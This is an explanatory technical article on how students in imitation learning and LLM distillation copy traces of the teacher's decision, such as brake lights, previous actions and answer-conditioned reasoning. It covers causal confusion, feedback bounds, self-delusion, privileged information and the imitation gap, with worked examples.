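# Leaked answers in training inputs: how students copy traces of the teacher's decision in imitation and distillation

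## How a teacher's answer enters the student's input

In imitation learning, a machine-learning model (the student) learns to reproduce the decisions of a teacher, such as a human driver, a radiologist or a larger language model. The student learns from records of the situations the teacher faced and the decisions the teacher made. This often works well, but one way it goes wrong is when the recorded situation already contains the decision. A trace is a part of the training input that reveals what the teacher decided, but that will be missing or mean something else when the student is used.

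*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard illustration, in which two neural networks with the same architecture learn to drive from recordings of a human driver. Network A receives the whole camera image, showing the windshield and dashboard, while network B receives the same image with the dashboard masked out. Both fit the recordings well, but on the road B drives properly and A does not. The dashboard has a light that comes on as soon as the driver brakes, so the rule "brake when the light is on" fits the recordings almost perfectly and is much simpler than any rule involving pedestrians. On the road, the light comes on only if A itself brakes, so when a pedestrian steps out, the light is off and A keeps going.

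De Haan and colleagues offer this as an illustration and did not test it, but later studies included similar experiments. In *AutoFocus-IL*, Gong, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) drew a red circle for the brake light, and arrows for steering and throttle, along the top of frames from the driving simulator CARLA. The icons had no effect on the car or on the expert's driving, but the driving score of the group's own method, designed to resist this kind of confusion, fell from 62.36 to 44.73 on routes from the training set. On new routes it fell from 30.17 to 26.76, a difference about as large as the measurement error. In *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) drew the player's previous action on the screen in 15 Atari games. A plain imitator scored lower in all 15. The loss was tiny in Freeway (22.43 to 22.14), but in Qbert the score fell by more than half.

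### One hundred frames at a traffic light

Networks A and B both learn by behavioural cloning, which is ordinary supervised learning from recorded observations to the expert's actions. The usual way to check a clone is to hold back some of the recordings and measure how well it predicts the expert's actions there, which gives the offline score. The deployed score is how well the student does when it acts on its own. The two scores usually agree for a photograph classifier, because its answer to one photograph doesn't affect the next. A driver's actions do affect the next frame, so its scores can differ. When de Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the screen in the game Pong, the clone had lower error on held-out demonstrations but earned less reward when it played.

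A small calculation shows how far apart the scores can get. It builds on an example from Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*. Take a recording of 100 frames at a traffic light. The expert brakes for the first 60 frames, the light turns green, and the expert drives for the remaining 40. Now consider a student with a single rule, which is to repeat the expert's previous action. The first frame has no predecessor, so there are 99 predictions to make. The rule gets frames 2 to 60 right, misses frame 61, and gets frames 62 to 100 right:

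$$\frac{59 + 39}{99} = \frac{98}{99} \approx 99.0\%$$

When this student drives the car, it never starts moving. It brakes first, so its previous action is always "brake" from then on, and it keeps braking whatever the colour of the light. Its one error in the offline test is on the only frame where the expert changed action, but an average over frames gives that frame the same weight as any other.

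A student that does respond to the light, but three frames late, misses frames 61, 62 and 63 and scores 96 out of 99, or 97.0%. Selecting by offline score would therefore favor the car that never moves. Doubling the frame rate widens the gap. The copying student then gets 198 of 199 right, while the slow one, now six frames late, stays at about 97%.

The student can infer the expert's previous action from two consecutive frames, even without a label that states it. If the scene has not shifted between them, the car was standing still. Wen and colleagues call copying the previous action in this way the copycat problem, and they expect it where an expert's actions are strongly correlated over time and easy to recover from the input. It is a common special case of causal confusion, in which a clone relies on things that accompany the expert's action but did not cause it.

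This problem differs from having test questions in the training data, because the copying student scores 99% on recordings it was not trained on. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) reports that overlap for the mathematics competition AIME 2024, whose problem statements were partly in the training data. Copying the teacher's answer also differs from learning ordinary teacher errors, because all 100 of the expert's actions were correct.

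### Distillation, and text that serves as its own input

Distillation is imitation with a model as the teacher. One of its uses, according to *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026), is moving a large model's abilities into a smaller one. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. The student can train on text the teacher wrote, or it can learn to match the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token. Those probabilities also carry information about the tokens the teacher didn't choose.

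If the text comes from the teacher, the student practises on the teacher's histories but later has to continue its own. When the student makes a wrong step, the teacher's finished solution doesn't show it how to continue. The same problem affects agents, which are models that work through a task by taking actions and using tools. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) describes students that learn decisions based on the histories in the teacher's corpus and then need guidance on the histories they produce.

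On-policy distillation supplies that guidance. The student receives a problem and writes a response. The teacher writes nothing. It processes the student's response and, at each position, returns its own probabilities for the next token given everything up to that point. A training step then moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's, and the loop starts again with a new response. Song and Zheng put this and the older kinds of distillation into one formula, which without its weighting term is

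$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_\mu}\left[ D\big(q(\cdot \mid s^T)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s)\big)\right]$$

Here $s$ is the student's input when it makes a decision, and $s^T$ is the teacher's. The teacher's probabilities are $q$, the student's are $\pi_\theta$, and $D$ measures how much they differ. The subscript $d_\mu$ stands for the source of the situations, which is the teacher's behaviour when the student trains on the teacher's text and the student's own in on-policy distillation.

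An answer can leak at two places in the formula. If $s$ contains a trace of the teacher's decision, the student can make $D$ small by copying the decision from it. If $s^T$ contains privileged information, meaning something that $s$ lacks, the student has to match decisions without having the grounds for them. On-policy distillation removes traces that the teacher left in the earlier text, since the student wrote that text, but the teacher may still have privileged information. Informed self-distillation relies on such information, because the teacher is the same model with a reference answer or solution in its prompt.

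When a student trains on fixed text, the text is both the target and part of the input, unlike in the dashboard example. To learn the 200th token of a solution, the student receives the problem and the first 199 tokens of the correct solution. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, show that this can cause failures even when nobody has added a hint. Their task is to find a route through a graph where several arms lead out from a central point and only one reaches the goal. Picking the right arm takes planning. But once the training text has revealed the first step, the student can find nearly every later step by looking up the only edge that leads onward. Most of the training signal goes into learning this lookup, and the models never learned to pick the right arm. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after the horse that seemed to do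 arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

Suppose a 1,000-token solution states its final answer at token 150. The student then learns the remaining 850 tokens with the correct answer in its input. It can fit them by learning how text continues once the answer is known, which is easier than learning to find the answer. In use, the student has to produce the answer itself at token 150, after little reasoning, and the 850 tokens that follow depend on a guess.

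### Three routes

Answers can enter training inputs in three ways. The input may contain the label or a consequence of it. The teacher may have used information that the student lacks, leaving traces in the teacher's output. The way the teacher works may also leave by-products in the data.

A chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung, is a consequence of the label, just as the brake light is. It has caused problems outside toy examples. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a network that detects collapsed lungs on X-rays. A radiologist reviewed its mistakes and noticed that the cases it missed often had no drain. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the network scored 0.94 on patients with a drain and 0.77 on those without, so it did worse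 on untreated cases, which are the dangerous ones. The overall score of 0.87 hid this gap because 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain.

One test of a newer model found a smaller effect. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on the image encoder of MedCLIP, a medical model that combines images and text, and got 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. The true gap could well be different, because the drain labels are unreliable. The group inspected five images by eye, and three showed a drain despite being labelled "no drain".

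Language models can copy a visible answer without any training. *Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes models that received hints from another agent's successful run in ALFWorld, a simulated household. Each hint ended with the action that completes the task, such as putting an object in its place. With the longer hint formats, models copied that last action out of order and performed worse as a result. When the hint was a plain numbered list of actions, they followed it from step 1.

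When only the teacher has the extra information, the student's prompt may contain no trace of it. Models are commonly taught to reason by sampling many reasoning texts and training on those that end in the correct answer. If no sample is correct, some pipelines show the generator the answer and ask for reasoning that reaches it. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, generated reasoning for the same 935 mathematics problems with and without the answer in view, and kept only correct texts in both cases. Of the texts written toward a known answer, 47.4% stated it within their first fifth, compared with 26.6% of the texts written without it. Students learned to state answers early too, even on new problems for which they had not been shown an answer. Most of the damage came from instructing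 the generator to work toward the answer, and only a little from making the answer visible to it.

A text that gives the answer early also exposes the teacher's private information to the student, because the answer becomes input for everything after it. Filtering for correct answers removes none of these texts. *HEAL* (2026), a distillation method that gives its teacher the answer as a hint, adds a judge model to look for reasoning that relies on the answer or works backward from it. Some traces are much more explicit. *Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026) reports that models trained with informed self-distillation referred to a "reference solution" that was not in their input.

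The two cases require different tests for a leak. Masking the dashboard exposes the leak through the brake light. When the teacher had the answer, the student's prompt contains nothing to mask, so the useful test is to run the teacher again without the answer and compare the results.

By-products are harder to identify, partly because most of them are harmless. Students pick up their teachers' style along with their abilities. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) reports that students reproduce grammatical patterns typical of their own teacher, and that these patterns remain after format markers, such as the tags around a model's reasoning, are removed. In coding, *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a smaller model that learned from its recorded work, and finds that the student inherited the teacher's entire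 vocabulary of actions. The student's successful runs shared 0.204 of the teacher's patterns of tool use and its failed runs 0.193, a difference too small to show that the mimicry helped.

A turn of phrase or a favourite command reveals the teacher's decision only if the two are correlated. Ink on skin can reveal a doctor's judgement if doctors tend to outline the moles that worry them. (The ink could also be called a consequence of the label; the line between these routes is not sharp.) *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* cites an earlier study of a network that separates moles from melanomas. When there were skin markings next to benign moles, the network rated several of the moles as more suspicious, and its specificity, the share of benign moles it correctly clears, dropped significantly.

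## Theory: why a student copies a trace it can see

A brake light on the dashboard predicts a driver's next action without influencing it. De Haan and colleagues explain this with a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect. Let $X^t$ be the scene at time $t$, including the dashboard, and let $A^t$ be the expert's action. The previous scene $X^{t-1}$ and the previous action $A^{t-1}$ have arrows to the parts of $X^t$, but only some of those parts, such as a pedestrian, have an arrow to $A^t$.

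When a pedestrian steps out, the driver brakes and the brake light comes on. In the next frame the pedestrian is still there, so the driver keeps braking. The light and the continued braking occur together because the pedestrian causes both. Such a common cause is called a confounder, and de Haan and colleagues treat the whole past, $(X^{t-1}, A^{t-1})$, as one. When the student drives, $A^{t-1}$ is the student's own action, so the pedestrian still goes together with correct braking but the light no longer does.

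### Setting the light by hand

An intervention sets a variable from outside, regardless of its usual causes. The notation is $do(X)$, and on the graph it means deleting every arrow into $X$. The driver brakes in nearly all recorded frames where the light is on, so the ordinary probability $P(\text{brake} \mid \text{light on})$ is close to 1. Measuring $P(\text{brake} \mid do(\text{light on}))$ would require wiring the light to stay on and watching the driver, who would brake no more often than usual.

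De Haan and colleagues describe any shift in the student's inputs as an intervention on $X^t$. A student that matches the expert's $P(A^t \mid do(X^t))$ for every $X^t$ is then robust to all such shifts, and they prove that its causal graph must be the expert's. The argument is short. Once the arrows into the scene are gone, a part of the scene can affect the action only through an arrow of its own. If the student's graph had an extra arrow from the light, student and expert would respond differently to some setting of the light. (The proof assumes that the effects of different arrows never cancel out exactly.)

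Robustness to every possible shift is a strong requirement. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) proves an approximate version, in which an agent that keeps its losses bounded across a large set of shifts must have learned an approximate causal model. A student that meets only a few mild shifts could perform adequately without learning such a model.

Recordings alone may not reveal which parts of the input cause the expert's action. The standard test is whether a part of the scene still carries information about the action once the past is known. De Haan and colleagues tried it on MountainCar, a control task with an underpowered car in a valley, after adding the previous action to the input. The two real causes shared 0.377 and 0.707 bits of information with the expert's action, and the previous action shared 0.654. Given the past, these figures fell to 0.013, 0.019 and 0.027,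 so the test would have classed none of the three as a cause. Fixed physics determines the car's present position from its past, so the position adds no information once the past is known, even though the expert acts on it. A longer recording would have the same problem.

### When copying is the most accurate rule

A student can end up copying without making any statistical mistake. Suppose a driver brakes in half of all frames, and the student sees two cues. The previous action equals the current one 95% of the time. A camera cue, say the apparent colour of a distant traffic light, is right 90% of the time. Given the current action, the cues are independent. If the previous action was "brake" and the camera cue points to "drive", the odds are

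$$\frac{P(\text{brake} \mid \text{cues})}{P(\text{drive} \mid \text{cues})} = \frac{0.95 \times 0.10}{0.05 \times 0.90} = \frac{19}{9}$$

Repeating the previous action is right in 19 of 28 such conflicts, and when the cues agree, both give the same action. The most accurate clone therefore repeats the previous action in every frame and ignores the camera. It scores 95% offline, and no rule based on these two cues can do better, regardless of network or dataset size. On the road, it repeats its first action forever and is right half the time.

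If the student instead samples its action in proportion to the probabilities, as language models often do, it switches in 9 of 28 conflicts. Some of those switches are wrong, which lowers the offline score, but the student no longer gets stuck. The road figures below assume that the correct action changes in 5% of frames, as it did in the recordings, and that the camera's errors are independent from frame to frame.

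| Student | Offline score | On the road |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the likelier action (always copies) | 95% | 50% |
| Samples its action | 92.9% | 82% |
| Uses only the camera | 90% | 90% |

Ranking these students by offline score gets their order on the road exactly backwards.

If the camera is perfect, the 0.10 in the formula becomes zero, and so do the odds of repeating. The best clone then follows the camera and makes no errors without using the previous action. But copying the previous action still fits 95% of the frames. As in the traffic-light recording, the only evidence against copying is in the few frames where the driver changes action.

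The imperfect camera is probably the more realistic case, since a student rarely sees everything the expert saw. *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (2026) warns that a student using such stand-in measurements can predict the expert very well in training and still fail when the measurements change.

### The feedback explanation

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, deny that copying is a causal error and object to the word "confounder". By the usual definition, the scene and the action are confounded only if $P(A \mid do(X))$ differs from $P(A \mid X)$. They argue that every relevant variable was observed in the experiments of de Haan and colleagues, so the two are equal. Behavioural cloning would then converge on the expert, given unlimited data that covers every situation, and any failure would be due to too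 little data or a student model that could not express the expert's rule.

According to Spencer and colleagues, feedback makes small errors compound. Suppose a clone errs on a fraction $\epsilon$ of the expert's frames and then acts for $T$ steps. In the worst case, its first error leads to a situation absent from the recordings, and every later decision is wrong too. The expected number of errors then grows like $T^2\epsilon$, whereas it would be $T\epsilon$ if the errors stayed isolated. The gap between training inputs and the inputs met in use is called covariate shift, and Spencer and colleagues distinguish three regimes of it.

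In the EASY regime, the student's model can express the expert's rule. With enough data, $\epsilon$ goes to zero and no error is left to compound, so the advice for this regime is to collect as much data as possible and use a flexible model.

In the GOLDILOCKS regime, the student cannot match the expert exactly, but the expert at least occasionally visits every situation the student will reach. If the student reaches none of them more than $C$ times as often as the expert did, cloning makes at most about $TC\epsilon$ errors. The copying car at the traffic light shows how this works. The situation "green light, previous action brake" occurred once in the recording and occurs 40 times when the copying student drives, so $C = 40$. With 99 decisions and one offline error in 99, the bound is

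$$TC\epsilon = 99 \times 40 \times \tfrac{1}{99} = 40,$$

which is exactly the number of green frames the car sits through. Spencer and colleagues propose weighting each recorded frame by this ratio, so the frame where the light changes would count 40 times. Estimating the ratio takes a simulator but no further help from the expert, and it brings the bound back to about $T\epsilon$.

In the HARD regime, the student cannot match the expert and will reach situations the expert never visited, so no recording shows how to recover from them. The $T^2\epsilon$ growth is unavoidable unless the expert labels situations the student has reached, as in DAgger.

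To support their view, Spencer and colleagues cloned experts on seven standard control benchmarks from 25 demonstrations each. Plain cloning came close to the expert on most of them, scoring −107.8 against the expert's −99.6 on MountainCar, for instance. They also repeated experiments in which de Haan and colleagues had found cloning weak, and report reasonable results with stronger optimization and other model classes. This is decent evidence that some published failures were in the EASY regime, but it doesn't carry over to a student with a 90% camera. Spencer and colleagues accept that a hidden common cause would make cloning fail even with infinite data.

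The $T^2\epsilon$ bound also depends on counting errors. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) analyses cloning with the logarithmic loss, which charges the student $\log(1/p)$ when it gave the expert's action probability $p$. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, and whose rule is among the student's options, it proves that

$$D_H^2 \le \frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

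Here $D_H$ is a distance between the student's complete runs and the expert's, $n$ is the number of demonstrations, $|\Pi|$ is the number of rules the student can choose from, and $\delta$ is the chance that the bound fails. The length of a run doesn't appear in the bound. The traffic light example shows why, since a student that is certain the driver will repeat makes only one error, but its loss for that error is infinite.

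### Self-delusion

In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) study the case that Spencer and colleagues set aside, in which the expert knows something the student cannot see. In their example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens the right box, so every box opened in the recordings contains a prize. A student trained on these recordings picks a box at random and then predicts a prize with certainty. The correct probability is one half, because the student's choice, unlike the expert's, is not evidence of where the prize is.

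The mistake compounds over several rounds. Ortega and colleagues use five slot machines, or arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. The student starts by giving each arm a 1/5 probability of being best, then pulls arm 3 at random and gets nothing. If it treats the pull as the expert's, the pull multiplies the odds of arm 3 over any other single arm by six, and the missing payout divides them by three. The odds therefore double, and the probability that arm 3 is best rises from 1/5 to 1/3 after a failure. If the student treats its pull as an intervention, only the payout counts and the probability falls to 1/13.

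In one of their simulations, arm 1 was best, but a student that made this mistake pulled arm 3 in 19 of 20 rounds. The three students that treated their own pulls as interventions had mostly settled on arm 1 by the end. Similarly, the words a language model has written are its own actions and the user's words are observations, but training a model only to continue text does not teach it to treat them differently.

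The severity of the delusion depends on where the evidence about the hidden fact comes from. In *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference*, Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues (2022) describe drivers who have seen a forecast and slow down for invisible ice. A student car might notice that it is driving fast and conclude that there is no ice. Vuorio and colleagues expect large delusions if the expert's decisions are the main clue to the hidden fact, and small ones if the environment soon reveals it.

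Self-delusion and copying the brake light look the same from the outside, since the student repeats itself in both cases. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) discusses them together as a "latching problem". For de Haan and colleagues, the common cause is the previous state and action, which the student may be able to see, but for Ortega and colleagues it is a variable that never appears in the student's input.

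### When interaction recovers the expert's value

A student that cannot see the hidden fact might still work it out over time. In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) give conditions under which the student eventually does as well as the expert. They assume that the hidden fact stays the same throughout an episode, that the student can use the full history of what it has seen and done, and that training is interactive, so the student learns from histories it produces itself.

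The history must eventually reveal enough about the context to judge actions as if the context were visible. The expert must be able to recover from any mistake at a bounded cost, $H$. The student's model must also be able to express a rule whose errors die out as the history grows. With $\epsilon_{\text{on}}(\infty)$ for the error that remains on the student's own histories in the long run, Swamy and colleagues prove that

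$$\lim_{T \to \infty} \frac{J(\text{expert}) - J(\text{student})}{T} \le \epsilon_{\text{on}}(\infty)\, H$$

where $J$ is the total reward over $T$ steps. If training drives the remaining error to zero, so does the gap in average reward. The student still does worse at the start of an episode, a shortfall that belongs to what researchers call the imitation gap, but those early losses average out.

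Behavioural cloning has a much weaker guarantee, because its bound adds up the errors from every step, including the early ones. Swamy and colleagues prove that cloning sometimes does perform as badly as this bound allows. In certain problems, the clone never matches the expert on its own histories, even though its error on the expert's histories shrinks to zero.

In runs of the five-armed problem with varying amounts of noise, interactive students matched the expert wherever the feedback carried any information. Clones either matched the expert or stayed on the first arm they had tried, and a slight change in the noise could switch them between these outcomes. The arithmetic above suggests why. If the feedback were right 95% of the time instead of 75%, a failure would divide the odds by 19, which outweighs the factor of six from the student's own pull. Clones also succeeded over a wider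 range of noise levels when the expert made more mistakes, since the expert's histories then looked more like the student's.

### Why networks find the easy cue first

None of this explains why a network would copy when a perfect camera makes copying the worse rule. Part of the answer is that networks tend to rely on simple features. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) reports that when several features were each sufficient to predict the label, networks relied on the simplest and ignored the rest.

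A network can rely on the easy feature even when that feature is less accurate. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, built artificial data with one feature that predicted the label correctly 90% of the time and another that did so 85% of the time but had a signal 64 times as strong. Networks relied on the stronger signal more than an ideal classifier would. This bias was larger in deeper networks and nearly absent in models without nonlinear layers.

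*Fighting Fire with Fire* (Wen, Qian and colleagues, 2022) proves a related result for imitation, using a mathematical approximation of network training. If two rules fit the training data equally well and one is linear in the input, then at some point in training the network follows the linear rule outside the training range. When the input includes the previous action, repeating that action is about the simplest linear rule possible.

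Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, try to predict how much data it takes to overcome the preference. They model a network as choosing the rule $p$ with the smallest total description,

$$L(p) + N \cdot D(p)$$

where $L(p)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, $N$ the number of examples, and $D(p)$ the extra bits per example that the rule's imperfect predictions cost. In the two-cue example with a perfect camera, copying costs about 0.286 bits per frame and following the camera costs none. If the camera rule took 10,000 more bits to describe (a made-up figure), the network would switch to it after about 35,000 frames. Marty and colleagues tested the theory on images of handwritten digits with misleading colours and watermarks. The dataset sizes at which networks switched features correlated at 0.976 with the predicted ones.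 Their examples were independent images, so feedback played no part.

### What more demonstrations would do

Under all of these accounts, a clone can score well on held-out recordings and still fail on the road, and interaction with the expert or the environment should help. Neither observation can therefore settle the dispute between the causal and feedback explanations. The accounts differ on whether more recordings of the expert would be enough.

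Spencer and colleagues expect passive recordings to be enough in the EASY regime. De Haan and colleagues doubt that such recordings can identify the causes, and turn to interventions. The two positions differ less than they seem to. With a perfect camera and recordings of every combination of cues, $P(A \mid X)$ and $P(A \mid do(X))$ coincide, and a flexible clone will eventually learn to follow the camera. Until then, the recordings alone don't settle which rule the clone learns, and a preference for simple features can determine whether it follows the camera or copies the trace. With a camera that is right 90% of the time, the clone with the best offline score copies the trace, however many recordings it has.

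Ortega and colleagues say that when the context is hidden, the bias remains "no matter how expressive the agent model is" and regardless of the amount of data. Vuorio and colleagues found a narrow exception. They prove that the correct policy can be recovered from infinitely many demonstrations of infinite length if the context is constant within each demonstration and the expert keeps returning to every combination of state and action. Even then, plain cloning doesn't recover it. Their procedure has to compare how the environment behaves in each recording with how it responds to the student, without treating the student's own choices as evidence.

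More data can even do harm. In one experiment by Marty and colleagues, watermarks predicted the label better than the digit did, but networks needed many examples to memorize them. The networks relied most on the digit at intermediate dataset sizes. With more data, they relied more on the watermarks, which would be useless in a new setting.

Robot experiments in simulation give the EASY regime some support. Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, trained policies on histories of up to 80 frames. With few demonstrations, long histories hurt performance on some tasks that didn't need them. More demonstrations reduced the drop in performance, and on one of those tasks it was no longer statistically significant. The network design also mattered, as one common design largely failed with long histories.

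Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *BPP*, are less optimistic, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length and demonstrations cover only a few of them. They trained a simulated robot to enter a password and added a second training task, predicting how many buttons it had already pressed. The robot got better at this prediction on the expert's recordings. But on its own runs, its prediction accuracy fell from 86% to 18%, and its success rate at entering the password fell from 56% to 19%. The history contained everything the robot needed, so a hidden context can't explain the result. The result fits the view of Spencer and colleagues that the problem arises in situations the expert rarely or never visited.

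## Theory: when only the teacher sees the answer

Researchers first studied privileged information as a way to help the student. Vapnik and Vashist (2009), in *A new learning paradigm*, considered training examples of the form $(x, x^*, y)$. After training, the student has to predict the label $y$ from the input $x$ alone. The teacher adds $x^*$, a further description of the example that is available only during training. Gavrilov (2012), in *SVM+*, repeats one of their examples, a medical forecast in which $x$ is a patient's current symptoms, $x^*$ is how the symptoms develop over the next three months, and $y$ is the outcome of the treatment after a year.

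Their algorithm, SVM+, uses the later symptoms to identify patients who are hard to predict. An ordinary support vector machine draws a boundary between two classes and allows some training examples to fall on the wrong side. The size of each violation is that example's slack. A student that knew every slack value in advance could stop trying to fit the exceptions. With $n$ examples, its error could then shrink in proportion to $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt{n}$, so 1,000 examples might be as useful as a million. SVM+ estimates the slack from $x^*$, but the finished classifier uses only $x$. *Quantifying the Value of Privileged Information Using a PAC-Bayesian Approach* (2026) makes the general point that the extra information changes how the student learns without changing what it can use afterwards.

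*Learning Using Privileged Information* (Vapnik and Izmailov, 2015) added a second mechanism, direct transfer of knowledge from teacher to student. *Unifying distillation and privileged information* (Lopez-Paz, Bottou and colleagues, 2015) recast this transfer as distillation. Suppose $x$ is the image of a biopsy, $x^*$ is an oncologist's report on it, and $y$ is whether the tissue is cancerous. A teacher learns to predict $y$ from the reports and assigns each training case a probability of cancer. A student then learns from the images to match a mixture of these probabilities and the true labels. Unlike a label, a probability can show that a case is borderline, as 0.6 does.

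In Lopez-Paz and colleagues' analysis, the student benefits if the teacher can learn from few examples and the student can imitate the teacher closely. It can't do so when the teacher's decisions depend on something the image doesn't show.

### The imitation gap

Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, worked out what a student learns in that case. Let $S$ be the complete situation and $f(S)$ the part of it that the student observes. If the student can represent any rule based on its observations, the best imitation is

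$$\pi_{\text{student}}(o) = \mathbb{E}\left[\pi_{\text{teacher}}(S) \mid f(S) = o\right]$$

The student takes each action with the teacher's average probability over all situations that look like $o$. This is because the student must respond identically to situations it can't tell apart, so only the teacher's average over them affects the loss, which is lowest when the student matches that average. Weihs and colleagues call the resulting difference between student and teacher the imitation gap.

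Their simplest example is a corridor with positions from $-N$ to $N$. The agent starts in the middle, and the goal is equally likely to be at either end. The teacher knows which end and walks straight there. The student sees only the square it is standing on, so until it reaches an end, it has no way to tell whether the goal is on the left or the right. The averaged teacher therefore goes left half the time and right half the time, and the student wanders at random. After $n$ steps of a random walk, the average squared distance from the start is $n$, so with $N = 10$ the student takes 100 steps on average to reach an end. Half the time this is the wrong end, and the student has to walk 20 squares to the other one, which brings the average to 110 steps.

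A student that picked a direction and kept to it would need 10 steps if it guessed correctly and 30 if it didn't. The gap narrows when the student can see farther. If it sees five squares in each direction, imitation takes 35 steps on average and a sensible search takes 15. In a two-dimensional version, Weihs and colleagues found that students learned better from teachers whose field of view was closer to their own.

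The average also depends on which histories the student trains on. The corridor result assumes that the student's earlier steps carry no information about the goal. In recordings of the teacher, the earlier steps do carry this information, because a teacher that has stepped right once always continues right. A student trained on those recordings would take its first step at random and then repeat it, which is the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues described. If it reached the wrong end, it would face a situation that never occurs in the recordings. Training on the student's own histories removes this trace, but the student still learns an average.

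Averaging can reduce the student's reward as well as waste its time. In another example from Weihs and colleagues, an agent chooses among four doors. The first gives a reward of 1 but needs a ten-digit code, with three options per digit. Of the other three, one gives 2 and two give −2, and only the teacher knows which is which. The teacher always opens the good door, so the student opens one of the three at random and loses 2/3 on average. It also never practises the code. Rewarding the student for good outcomes after imitation may not help, since it would have to find one code among 59,049 by chance.

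Sometimes the student needs an action the teacher never takes. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a puzzle that has gold behind one door and a tiger behind the other. Opening the gold door gives a reward of 10, and opening the tiger door gives −100. The agent can listen first for a reward of −1, and in the simplest version listening always reveals where the tiger is. The teacher already knows this and never listens, so no average of its actions includes listening. An imitator therefore opens a door at random, for an average reward of −45, while listening first would give 9 (ignoring a small discount for delay).

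Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026), in *RAIL*, state a condition under which there is no gap:

$$a^T \perp o^T \mid o^S$$

The symbol $\perp$ means "is independent of". Once the student's observation $o^S$ is known, the rest of the teacher's observation $o^T$ must not affect the teacher's action $a^T$. The condition fails if the teacher acts differently in two situations that look the same to the student. If such situations occur with any frequency, no student can bring the imitation loss to zero. That doesn't always matter in practice. For example, a teacher might use a map the student lacks to choose between two equally good roads, and a student that chose at random would arrive just as quickly.

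### Informed self-distillation, step by step

Informed self-distillation follows the same loop as on-policy distillation, with the teacher seeing a reference solution that the student does not see. Robert and Qader describe one round as follows.

1. The student writes a response, of at most 1,024 tokens in the paper that introduced the method.
2. The teacher, which keeps the model's weights from before training, processes that response after a prompt with the problem, the reference solution and an instruction to reason in its own way.
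3. At every position in the response, student and teacher each assign a probability to every possible next token. The Qwen3 models used in much of this work have about 150,000.
4. The loss is the difference between the two sets of probabilities, averaged over positions, with a cap on how much any single token can contribute.
5. The update changes only the student's weights.

At the start, the teacher and student have the same weights, so every difference in step 3 comes from the teacher's prompt. *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) calls this setting information-asymmetric, as opposed to ordinary on-policy distillation, where a stronger teacher receives the same input as the student.

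### The part of the loss that stays

Yang and colleagues argue in *Self-Distilled RLVR* that the loss in step 4 can never reach zero. Let $X$ be the problem, $Y_{<t}$ the response so far, $Y_t$ the next token and $R$ the reference. Their argument relies on the conditional mutual information $I(Y_t; R \mid X, Y_{<t})$, which measures how much better, on average, someone who knows the problem and the response so far could predict the teacher's next token if they also knew the reference. It is zero if the reference makes no difference to the teacher.

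The difference between the two sets of probabilities is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only if they are identical. At a fixed position, write $q_r(v)$ for the teacher's probability of token $v$ given reference $r$, $\pi(v)$ for the student's, and $\bar q(v)$ for the teacher's average over references. The divergence is the average of $\log q_r(v) - \log \pi(v)$ over tokens drawn from the teacher. Adding and subtracting $\log \bar q(v)$ splits this difference in two:

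$$\log q_r(v) - \log \pi(v) = \big[\log q_r(v) - \log \bar q(v)\big] + \big[\log \bar q(v) - \log \pi(v)\big]$$

The loss also averages over references. The bracket with $\pi$ in it doesn't depend on $r$, so its average is the same as if the tokens came from $\bar q$. That average is the loss of a student aiming at the averaged teacher, which Yang and colleagues call the ideal loss $\mathcal{L}^*$. The average of the other bracket is the mutual information by definition. Therefore

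$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}^* + I(Y_t; R \mid X, Y_{<t})$$

Suppose a problem has two good methods, algebra and geometry, and the reference uses each half the time. At the token that determines the method, the teacher assigns probability 0.9 to the method in its reference and 0.1 to the other. The best student assigns 0.5 to each. Its ideal loss is zero, but its actual loss is 0.53 bits, which further training cannot reduce. The corridor example has the same structure, with a choice of direction instead of method.

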